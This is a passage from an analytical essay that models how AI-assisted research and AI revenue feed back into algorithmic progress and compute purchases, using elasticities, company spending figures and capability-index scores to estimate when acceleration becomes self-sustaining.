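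With an *r* of 1, algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to everyone's total research effort to date. Suppose a developer's researchers suddenly become four times as fast and stay at that speed, while hiring and new chips continue to triple research effort each year. The uplift immediately doubles research effort. Methods improve twice as fast at first, but this boost to the rate of improvement soon begins to fade.

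| Time since the uplift arrived | Pace of progress in methods, compared with no uplift | Algorithmic efficiency, compared with no uplift |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.0× | 1.0× |
| Six months | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| One year | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| Two years | 1.06× | 1.9× |

After two years, the researchers still work four times as fast as they would without AI. But they have already found the improvements that would otherwise have come next, so each further percentage gain takes almost twice as much effort. The developer keeps a lead of about seven and a half months over where it would have been without AI, because its methods end up twice as efficient.

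To keep methods improving at double speed, the uplift has to keep rising. Efficiency would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and if *r* is 1, research effort would also have to grow ninefold. Hiring and additional chips triple effort each year, so AI would have to triple it again. Since effort rises only with the square root of labour uplift, the uplift would have to grow ninefold a year, from 4 at the start to 12 after six months and 36 after a year. With an *r* of 1.5, it would still have to reach about 17 after a year. Cotra similarly thinks an uplift of four to nine might have been enough to double Anthropic's overall progress at first, but that after several months at the higher pace the company may need about ten.

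Better models could supply this rising uplift. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

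If every new model brought a step of that size across a researcher's whole job, developers would need a new model about every three months for the uplift to grow ninefold a year. That would be difficult because a leading training run can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model they have already trained. The script is also a favourable case, because its running time is easy to measure. A model that is 1.8 times as helpful with such a task may be little better at choosing which research to do. METR (2026) regards the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the loop.

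### The slow corporations

All of these results depend on how much researchers' speed matters when compute is fixed. No company has tested this by slowing down its staff for a year. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers the question using three imaginary companies, each with total compute equivalent to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
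|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading developer | Like a leading developer that has expanded fast | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp has an enormous number of chips, but its few researchers have only a week to decide how to use them. The essay's author guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp has a very large number of AI researchers that run 50 times as fast as people. The author argues that if the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp speeds up progress at least tenfold, the similar step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by about as much. The author's best guess for this second step is twentyfold. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks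 fast AI researchers would add little because experiments are the bottleneck should expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

AutomatedCorp belongs to the period after full automation, but comparing SlowCorp with NormalCorp also helps check the arithmetic for partial automation. The essay assumes that people working in parallel get in each other's way, so five times the staff provides only about three times the labour. With roughly 50 times as long to work, NormalCorp then has about 150 times SlowCorp's labour. With an elasticity of one half, it should make about 12 times as much progress, which is close to the author's guess even before allowing for NormalCorp's better researchers. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would make only 4.5 times as much, so SlowCorp's 800 people would achieve in one week what NormalCorp's 4,000 achieve in almost 12. That seems too much for SlowCorp, which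 is a reason to doubt the lowest elasticity and the 39-fold uplift that goes with it, though this is only an intuition about a hypothetical company.

Most of the objections concern whether losing labour is comparable to gaining it. A week may be too short for people to even start a project, which would exaggerate the effect of slower work on SlowCorp, so the author suggests giving it two weeks instead. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, and a company may suffer more from having no outstanding people than it would gain from having thousands of them.

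A more general version of the objection is that developers already balance their spending on staff and chips, so SlowCorp's shortage of labour could hurt research much more than AutomatedCorp's abundance would help. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly improves the harvest. The author replies that research compute has grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet, the image-recognition model that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, and research kept working across that whole range. It would be a coincidence if extra labour stopped helping just beyond the present ratio of people to chips. Researchers who thought 50 times more slowly than humans would be wrong to make the same objection about human speed.

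A commenter on the essay objects to this reply, arguing that research is limited by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Chips multiplied after 2012, but so did the size of leading training runs, so the number of these experiments did not grow nearly as much as compute did. If so, the history doesn't show that researchers can do without such experiments. The commenter doubts that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, because those models were too weak for researchers to learn anything from the experiments.

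The author answers that a company with very fast researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. It might use a thousandth of the training compute, a loss the author equates with a bit over four years of progress in methods, and make up for it by working much faster. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but others may appear only at large scale. If the critic is right, the relevant measure of compute is how many near-frontier experiments a developer can run, and that number rises only when its experiment compute grows faster than the size of its training runs.

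## Where the two feedbacks share chips, reinforce each other and come apart

To run more experiments, a developer has to buy more chips or take them from another use, such as serving customers. The two loops therefore compete in the short run. Over a year or two they mostly help each other, because sales pay for experiments and better methods reduce the cost of serving customers.

### Four uses for a chip

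A chip that serves customers brings in money, which feeds the revenue loop. A chip that runs AI for the developer's own researchers, or tests their ideas, feeds the research loop. A chip that trains the next model feeds both loops, because customers and researchers will use that model.

These uses overlap a little. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly publish how they use their chips, with a separate entry for customer conversations that later become training data. A chip that handles one of these conversations earns money and also helps train the next model. The proposal also counts idle chips, such as spares and new racks not yet in use.

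Developers can't always move chips between serving customers and research. Microsoft uses some chips to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that OpenAI may be unable to switch those chips to research. When developers can choose, they consider more than what earns most this quarter. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao: "There's a level of compute for model development that we will not go below". He accepted that this could make it harder to serve customers.

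### How developers divide their chips

Final training runs use only a small share of developers' compute. Epoch AI estimated that they took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, and Cunningham and colleagues report similar proportions for Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If they ran at a third of their peak speed, they could do 10^26 operations in less than two days. Most of the chips bought with revenue must therefore help the next model indirectly, through experiments or further sales.

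Estimates of how compute is split between serving customers and research are rougher. Epoch AI says that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, and its figures for Claude models sold through cloud companies imply that serving customers took 40 to 50 percent.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the company wants the public to be able to follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of July 13 to 20, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of the company's AI research and development compute, and safety work used about 6 percent. These are shares of research compute only, and a single week may be unusual. It is unclear how much of the 12 percent ran the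 AI models themselves and how much ran experiments the models had started.

If half of Anthropic's nearly $10 billion of third-quarter compute spending went to research, as in 2025, the 12 percent of research compute used for AI-driven research cost about $600 million. Serving customers would have cost about eight times as much.

In one project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, at a compute cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

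OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, says that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but OpenAI hasn't published the share itself. It must have started below 1 percent, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. If it started at 0.1 percent, it reached 10 percent, close to Anthropic's figure for AI-driven research. OpenAI's use of AI agents, measured in *tokens* (the pieces of text that models read and write), grew about 22-fold in the same period. OpenAI cautions that neither number measures research progress.

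Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless take the 100-fold rise as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. They reason that a developer spending its budget well will move money between inputs until an extra dollar adds the same amount to research whichever input it buys. Under standard assumptions, an input's share of the research budget then equals its elasticity, which is the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by one percent. If AI-driven research takes 12 percent of the compute, it takes a smaller share of a budget that also includes salaries, so one percent more AI-driven research adds at most about 0.12 percent to research effort. Even if a developer misjudges the returns, its spending still shows what it believes them to be.

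Greenblatt's formula shows why the share could rise so quickly. Suppose a developer takes 12 percent of its experiment chips and uses them to run AI for its researchers. Losing those experiments slows progress in methods by about 6 percent, since 0.88^0.45 is 0.94. Researchers need to become only 11 percent faster to offset that loss, and Kwa's central estimate of the uplift at Anthropic was about 2.5 times. The first chips used this way therefore add much more progress than the lost experiments would have. Later ones add less, because a researcher can direct only so many agents and new ideas still need chips for testing.

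### Money for experiments, cheaper customers

The research loop needs a growing supply of experiment compute, which revenue can buy. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training a language model, that were used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. If chips become 30 percent more powerful per dollar each year, a developer would have to raise its experiment budget by about 54 percent a year to keep making such discoveries at the same rate. As Tadepalli argues, faster researchers need even more compute for their experiments.

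AI-accelerated research also helps the revenue feedback by making models less expensive to serve. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes using GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. The new kernels cut the total cost of serving customers by 20 percent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small "draft" model that guesses the next few tokens for the main model to check all at once. Better guesses made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

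A 20 percent saving lets the same chips serve 25 percent more customers. That is worth a lot to a company short of chips, and customers need not notice any difference in the model. Alternatively, the developer can give research more compute without training a new model or ordering more chips. If half of its chips had been serving customers, that work now needs only 40 percent, and research's share rises from 50 to 60 percent. This 20 percent increase in experiment compute speeds up progress in methods by about 8.5 percent on Greenblatt's formula.

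This is a one-time gain, however. To free another tenth of its chips, the developer would have to cut the compute needed to serve each request by a further 25 percent, and growing demand may use up the freed chips first. Usage tends to grow when serving takes less compute, especially at a company that would otherwise turn customers away.

### How long each loop takes

Better methods can take effect quickly when they apply to an existing model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9 and on July 29 described the savings that Sol had found. Methods that require a new model take longer, usually a few months.

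Developers can turn extra revenue into compute only after signing contracts and waiting for construction. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to large expansions with Amazon and Google. Epoch AI notes that Amazon aimed to have one gigawatt of its own chips running for Anthropic within the year, while the rest of the new capacity would arrive over several years. Delivering and installing chips also takes time. Epoch AI assumes that a developer starts using a chip 1.5 to 6 months after Nvidia records the sale. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but had cut this to weeks by the end of that year.

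Developers can shorten the wait by renting a data centre that is already running, as Anthropic did from xAI, or by ordering chips before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops compute growth. If a developer forecasts its sales correctly, the chips and the money to pay for them can arrive at about the same time, so the wait matters most when sales exceed the forecast.

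A slow loop can still be as strong as a fast one. Suppose a new method raises effective compute by 10 percent, and each loop has a strength of one half, so that it returns half of any gain on each pass. The research loop takes three months per pass and the revenue loop a year. Considering each loop alone, the total gain would be:

| Time since the first gain | Research loop | Revenue loop |
|---|---|---|
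| At once | 10% | 10% |
| Six months | 17.5% | 10% |
| One year | 19.4% | 15% |
| Two years | 20.0% | 17.5% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

Both loops double the original gain, but the research loop produces nearly all of its effect before the revenue loop has produced half of its own. Evidence from a single year will therefore understate the revenue loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic feedbacks out of their main calculation, partly because they expect them to be slower. That is reasonable for the next few months but less so for a forecast to 2030, because by then revenue earned in 2026 will have paid for a great many chips.

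### Better at research, no more useful to customers

We have assumed so far that the same improvements in capability help both customers and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues instead split capability in two. *Narrow capability* is the ability to improve algorithms, and it is all the research loop needs. *Broad capability* is the ability to produce things of economic value, and sales depend on it.

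The two could separate because an AI model learns most easily when a computer can check its work, as it can with a program's speed. Whether a business plan is wise may take years to find out, and there may be little good data to learn from. Better algorithms could then keep making models better at finding still better algorithms, while each improvement did less for customers. If training compute is fixed,

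growth in broad capability = (passthrough from algorithmic efficiency) × (growth in algorithmic efficiency)

where the *passthrough* is the percentage gain in broad capability from one percent more algorithmic efficiency. Suppose AI help makes methods improve twice as fast, but the passthrough halves. Broad capability then grows exactly as fast as before. The developer's researchers would be living through a boom that its customers could not detect.

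Some recent evidence fits this pattern. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Judgement has improved more slowly. In a set of research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, the best Claude model of November 2025 proposed a better next step 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent. These results are only loosely comparable, because the percentage can't exceed 100 while the speed-up has no obvious limit.

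OpenAI's results allow a more direct comparison because the company reports its models' scores on both a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis and an internal index of AI research tasks, such as debugging experiments and improving another model.

| | General index | AI research index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.8 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.0 | 56.3 |
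| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 | 57.9 |

Terra scores about the same as the older GPT-5.5 on the general index but 15 points higher on AI research. Some of that lead comes from OpenAI deliberately training the GPT-5.6 models to write kernels, which is one of its tests of research ability. But Terra also beat GPT-5.5 on several tests of office work and costs half as much, so customers had good reasons to prefer it despite the similar general score.

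The two feedbacks are unlikely to separate completely while so many customers want code. Programming is easy to check, useful for AI research and one of the main things that developers sell. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification for this reason. They add that a model built to optimise algorithms might discover one that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly improve everything else. Narrow capability can also increase profits without improving other capabilities, as OpenAI's cheaper kernels did.

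Revenue can also grow without helping research much. GPT-5.6 is better than its predecessor at following the fonts and layouts of a company's slide template, an improvement that office workers will pay for but that does little for someone debugging a training run. Researchers whose time is expensive may also use a model that most customers find too expensive. Willison (2026) quotes a Financial Times story reporting that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived, although the company's annualized revenue had climbed to $65 billion by July.

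The developer can still spend growing sales revenue on experiments even if AI becomes no more helpful to researchers. But if AI becomes more helpful while sales stay flat, the developer gets no extra money for chips, and its faster researchers will eventually have to wait for them.

### Models that only the staff can use

Every developer uses its models before it sells them, so for a time a new model contributes to the research loop but earns no revenue. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about their productivity with Mythos Preview, which it did not describe publicly until April. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 internally, its researchers' average daily token output rose to more than twice the peak reached with GPT-5.5.

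The head start is currently modest. If the new model makes researchers 1.8 times as fast as the old one did, as in METR's pilot experiment on a single, favourable task, methods improve 1.38 times as fast (1.8^0.55) with the same chips. Each month of early access then adds about 11 days of progress, and probably fewer across a researcher's whole job.

A developer's staff can go on using a model after its release, so delaying the release does not gain the developer those days. Delay helps only by saving the chips that would have served the model to customers and by keeping it away from researchers at rival companies. The developer also loses sales while it waits. If a new model would have raised Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by a tenth, each month of waiting would have cost the company about $570 million. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen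 35 percent in less than two months, and linked the jump to the launch of GPT-5.6.

By these sums, a developer does better to sell a finished model promptly, at least while sales are growing this fast and people still do much of the research. That would change if a chip became worth more running AI researchers than serving customers. This might happen first with a very large model, because a developer could afford to run it for a few thousand employees long before it could afford to offer it to a billion users. The public would then see the model's effect on research only when a later model came out.

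## When the two feedbacks together become self-sustaining

The two loops can sustain an acceleration together even if neither is strong enough to do so alone. If the research loop returned 60 percent of any gain in capability and the revenue loop returned another 50 percent, each gain would lead to a slightly larger one. Progress would then keep speeding up even if developers stopped hiring and investors put in no more money than before.

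Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when the two feedbacks become self-sustaining, using a general model of economic growth in which advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to AI and point out that it can describe either a whole economy or a single company. For a developer, the budget that customers and investors provide takes the place of economic output.

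### The three-part condition

The condition combines eight elasticities. The "pace of methods" here means the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year.

| Symbol | One percent more of this | changes this by the given percentage |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | algorithmic efficiency | capability |
| *t* | training compute | capability |
| *d* | training data | capability |
| *c* | capability | pace of methods |
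| *e* | experiment compute | pace of methods |
| *k* | inference compute for the developer's own research | pace of methods |
| *h* | algorithmic efficiency | pace of methods (downwards) |
| *y* | capability | budget |

The symbol *h* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *h* is 0.5, a developer whose methods are 10 percent better improves them about 5 percent more slowly, because it has used up some of the easy ideas.

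Suppose capability grows steadily at *G* percent a year. The budget then grows at *y* × *G* percent. If the developer always divides its budget the same way and prices don't change, its data and all three kinds of compute grow at that rate too.

Better models raise the pace of methods by *c* × *G* percent a year, and the extra chips raise it by another (*e* + *k*) × *y* × *G* percent. Meanwhile the search gets harder, which lowers the pace by *h* percent for each percent that efficiency grows. The pace holds steady when these effects cancel out, and that happens when

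growth in algorithmic efficiency = (c + (e + k) × y) × G ÷ h

Each percent of growth in efficiency adds *a* percent to capability, and each percent of growth in training compute and data adds *t* + *d* percent. Adding these up and dividing by *G* gives *S*, the share of any growth that the feedbacks return:

S = (a × c ÷ h) + y × (t + d) + (y × a × (e + k) ÷ h)

Here *a* × *c* ÷ *h* is the strength of the research loop. The revenue loop has two branches. The branch through training compute and data has a strength of *y* × (*t* + *d*), and the branch through the chips researchers use has a strength of *y* × *a* × (*e* + *k*) ÷ *h*. Acceleration sustains itself when these three strengths add up to more than one.

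For example, if *a* = 0.5, *h* = 1, *c* = 0.8 and *e* + *k* = 0.8, the research loop has a strength of 0.4. If *y* = 0.3 and *t* + *d* = 0.6, the revenue loop adds 0.18 through training compute and data and 0.12 through research, for a total of 0.3.

The simple sum works only if *h* is above zero and *y* × (*t* + *d*) is below one. If that product were above one, a developer could accelerate by buying chips and data, without finding a better method.

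### Growth below the threshold

Some growth has outside causes, such as hiring, cheaper chips and investors who would have paid in any case. Call the growth that these would produce without any feedback *X*. Total growth is *X* plus whatever the feedbacks return:

G = X + S × G, so G = X ÷ (1 − S)

With constant elasticities, feedbacks below the threshold multiply outside growth by 1 ÷ (1 − *S*), and progress would gradually slow if outside growth stopped. Above the threshold, growth has no steady rate, because each year's growth causes faster growth in the next.

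Suppose outside causes alone would raise the Epoch Capabilities Index by 4.2 points a year. With a research loop of 0.4 and a revenue loop of 0.3, the index would rise by 14 points a year, which matches its actual rate.

| | Sum of loop strengths | Multiplier | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loops | 0.7 | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| Without the research loop | 0.3 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Without the revenue loop | 0.4 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
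| Without either | 0 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

Removing the research loop lowers the index by 8 points, and removing the revenue loop lowers it by 7. The sum, 15 points, is more than the index gained in the whole year, although the two loops together account for only 9.8. The separate effects sum to more than the joint effect because each loop amplifies what the other produces. For example, a better method found with AI help raises sales, which pay for chips, so removing the research loop also removes those chips.

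The research loop alone would add 2.8 points to outside growth, and the revenue loop alone would add 1.8. Running both together adds another 5.2 points, and any way of dividing these between the loops is a convention. In this example, the research loop's share of progress ranges from 20 percent, if it is switched on before the revenue loop, to 57 percent, if it is switched on after.

The multiplier determines the final growth rate, which takes longer to reach as the sum approaches one. At a sum of 0.7, growth reaches 83 percent of its final rate after four passes around the loops. At 0.9, the multiplier is 10, but growth reaches only 41 percent of its final rate after four passes. Because turning money into working chips can take a year or more, a developer close to the threshold could spend much of a decade approaching its final rate.

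A sum above one may not produce a lasting acceleration, because the elasticities can change. If they stayed constant, capability would become infinite in a finite time, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. They expect the elasticities to change, for example because AI runs out of the kinds of improvements it is good at finding. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive within six years, but the simulation assumes AI has fully automated software research and 5 percent of the work in other research sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model as long as automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

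### The research loop on its own

Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the research loop. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, and ask how much a one-point gain on the ECI would have to increase research effort to produce another one-point gain.

Each *e*-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 ECI points, so one percent more algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which suggests that one percent more effort eventually brings one percent more efficiency. A developer therefore needs about 15 percent more research effort (1 ÷ 6.5) to gain another point.

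As an example, the paper puts Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive, the research loop would have been self-sustaining. This would be hard to test on a single pair of models. Epoch AI now scores the two at 157.7 and 155.9, a gap of nearly two points, and each score is uncertain by about two points either way.

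Cunningham and colleagues base the actual gain on the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. They assume that AI gave no uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Each point therefore produced 9 × 0.065, or a little under 0.6, of a further point. A research loop of that strength is below the threshold but would still multiply outside growth by about 2.5.

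Writing for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. The fourfold uplift is its weakest input, and the paper itself says the figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and objected to its sample size and the framing of its questions, noting also that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about their own uplift. In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and value is the better guide to research effort.

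The same respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The best ECI score rose by about 14 points over that year, so the multiplier grew by about 3 percent per point, which implies a loop strength of only 0.2.

The calculation also treats a speedup in people's work as an equal increase in research effort, although research effort also depends on chips. With a labour elasticity of 0.55, making researchers four times as fast multiplies research effort by only 2.1. The 16-point gap may also be too small, because it ends at Opus 4.8, while the staff were describing Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026, the gap was 21 points.

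The loop can also be estimated from spending, since an input's share of a well-spent research budget equals its elasticity. Using older studies, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that improving a model by one ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of it. In July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute. Even if it took the same share of the whole research budget, including salaries, one more ECI point would raise research effort by only 2 to 4 percent. For one point to raise research effort by 15 percent, AI would have to take at least half of the budget.

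| Basis of the estimate | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Strength of the research loop |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 15% | 1.0 |
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% | 0.6 |
| Fourfold uplift over 21 points | 7% | 0.4 |
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points, labour elasticity of 0.55 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Kwa's 2.5-fold uplift, treated the same way | 3% | 0.2 |
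| AI's share of research spending | 2–4% | 0.1–0.2 |

All the alternatives are below 0.6, but they reflect past gains. The first useful coding agents may have added little per point and the latest ones much more. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The spending estimate rises in proportion to AI's share of the budget, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference rose a hundredfold within six months. In METR's pilot experiment, people were 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, which scores 7.5 points lower. That is a gain of 8 percent per point, although the experiment used a single favourable task and counted only people's time. The calibration was also published before METR tentatively attributed most of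 the acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

The estimated return to research effort could also be wrong. It equals one only because efficiency and effort both seem to triple each year, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With tenfold growth, the return would be about 2.1 and the fourfold uplift would imply a loop strength of about 1.2, above the threshold. But at 6.5 points per *e*-fold, tenfold efficiency growth alone would add 15 ECI points a year, more than the 14 the index has been gaining from all causes, including growth in training compute. For tenfold growth in efficiency and threefold growth in training compute to together add only 14 points a year, the slope would have to be about 4 points per *e*-fold, and the loop strength would then be about 0.75, below the threshold.

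### A rough figure for the revenue loop

No published estimate measures the revenue loop on the same scale, and Cunningham and colleagues leave that for future work. The following calculation is an original illustration.

Suppose a developer's budget triples in a year, as OpenAI's compute spending has been doing according to Epoch AI. Suppose also that capability rises by 14 ECI points that year and that this gain causes all of the budget's growth. Each point then raises the budget by about 8 percent (3^(1/14) ≈ 1.08), so *y* is about 0.08 when capability is measured in ECI points.

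With an 8 percent larger budget, the developer can train its next model with 8 percent more compute, which adds 8 × 0.065, or about half a point. The branch through training compute therefore has a strength of about 0.5, not counting any benefit from extra data.

The developer can also give its researchers 8 percent more compute for experiments and AI help. How much that raises research effort depends on compute's share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would leave up to two thirds for compute. With a two-thirds share, research effort rises by a little over 5 percent, and algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by the same percentage. This adds about a third of a point, for a strength of about 0.35.

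Anthropic's spending in 2025 is consistent with these proportions. Epoch AI puts the company's total expenses at $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to research compute and $2.7 billion to serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion paid for staff and everything else. Even if all of it had gone to researchers, compute would have made up 59 percent of research costs.

The revenue loop's total strength would then be about 0.85. Adding the research loop's 0.6 gives 1.45, well above the threshold of one. This is an upper limit because it assumes that capability caused all of the budget growth. If capability caused only half of that growth, the revenue loop would be half as strong, and the total would be about one.

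| Strength of the research loop | Capability caused none of the budget growth | A quarter | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 1.45 |

With the research loop at 0.6, the total passes one if capability caused about 47 percent of budget growth. With the research loop at 0.2, that share would have to be 94 percent. A modest revenue loop could therefore be enough to push a strong research loop over the threshold.

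### How the total could be wrong

The share of budget growth that capability caused matters most, and nobody has measured it. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion, according to figures Epoch AI uses, so customers could have covered at most 46 percent of its expenses. If capability also caused 46 percent of its budget growth, the total would be 0.99 with the research loop at 0.6. But the share of expenses that customers cover is not the same as the share of budget growth that capability caused, because investors may be responding to a better model and customers may be signing up for an old one. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its operating costs, which makes a high capability-caused share more plausible than it was in 2025.

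The illustration also assumes that tripling the budget triples the compute it buys. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI expected its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would also mean growth of 2.5-fold a year. If a tripled budget buys only 2.5 times the compute, the revenue loop's strength falls from 0.85 to about 0.7, and capability must have caused 56 percent of budget growth for the total to reach one.

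Local opposition can further weaken the link between money and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Budgets may also become less responsive as they grow, since AI spending cannot keep tripling for long once it is a sizeable part of the economy.

All three routes end with more effective compute, so every term depends on the slope of 6.5 points per *e*-fold, which may be too high. With a slope of 5, the total in the table for a research loop of 0.6 and half of budget growth would fall from 1.03 to 0.79.

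Using compute's share of costs to estimate its effect on research is also risky, because it assumes that developers divide their money well and that the next dollar buys about as much as the last. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each one percent of extra speed. If other research is similar, buying more inference compute for AI agents doing research will soon produce little further progress.

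Other omissions from the three-part condition would raise the total. The condition treats the number of researchers as an outside input, but revenue pays for hiring too. If staff costs were a third of research spending and hiring kept pace with the budget, this would add at most about 0.17. Hiring probably grows more slowly than the budget, because experienced researchers are harder to find than chips are to rent. Better data would also add something, as would methods that reduce the compute needed for inference, because the same chips could then run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues model this inference effect as an extra loop and show that it could push the total past one even when the main research loop falls short, although they read the NanoGPT result as a sign that the extra loop is currently weak.

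The steady rise in capability is evidence against a total well above one. When growth is steady, the feedbacks can account for at most all of it, so the total must be below one if outside causes supply any. Epoch AI describes the rise of the best score since September 2024 as linear. The score rose 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Over the same period, developers hired many more people and investors put in large sums, some of which would have come anyway.

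If the total passed one only recently, that record probably wouldn't show it yet. Coding agents had little effect on research before 2025, and the chips that developers ordered with 2026 revenue are still arriving. The scores are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate acceleration. If Fable 5's score were 165.8, the top of its 90 percent confidence interval, the best score would have risen about a quarter faster after GPT-5 than before it.

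## Forecasting models in which spending responds to AI's economic value

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration gives a threshold, but to predict when AI will reach it, a forecaster also has to specify how much is spent on AI each year and why. Two well-known models tie that spending to the amount of valuable work AI can do. In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, spending grows faster once AI can do a certain share of the world's work. In GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, an imaginary planner invests as much in AI as its future benefits to the whole world justify. Neither model includes a company that sells access to its AI and buys chips with the proceeds, so both represent the revenue loop only indirectly.

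### From effective compute to automated tasks

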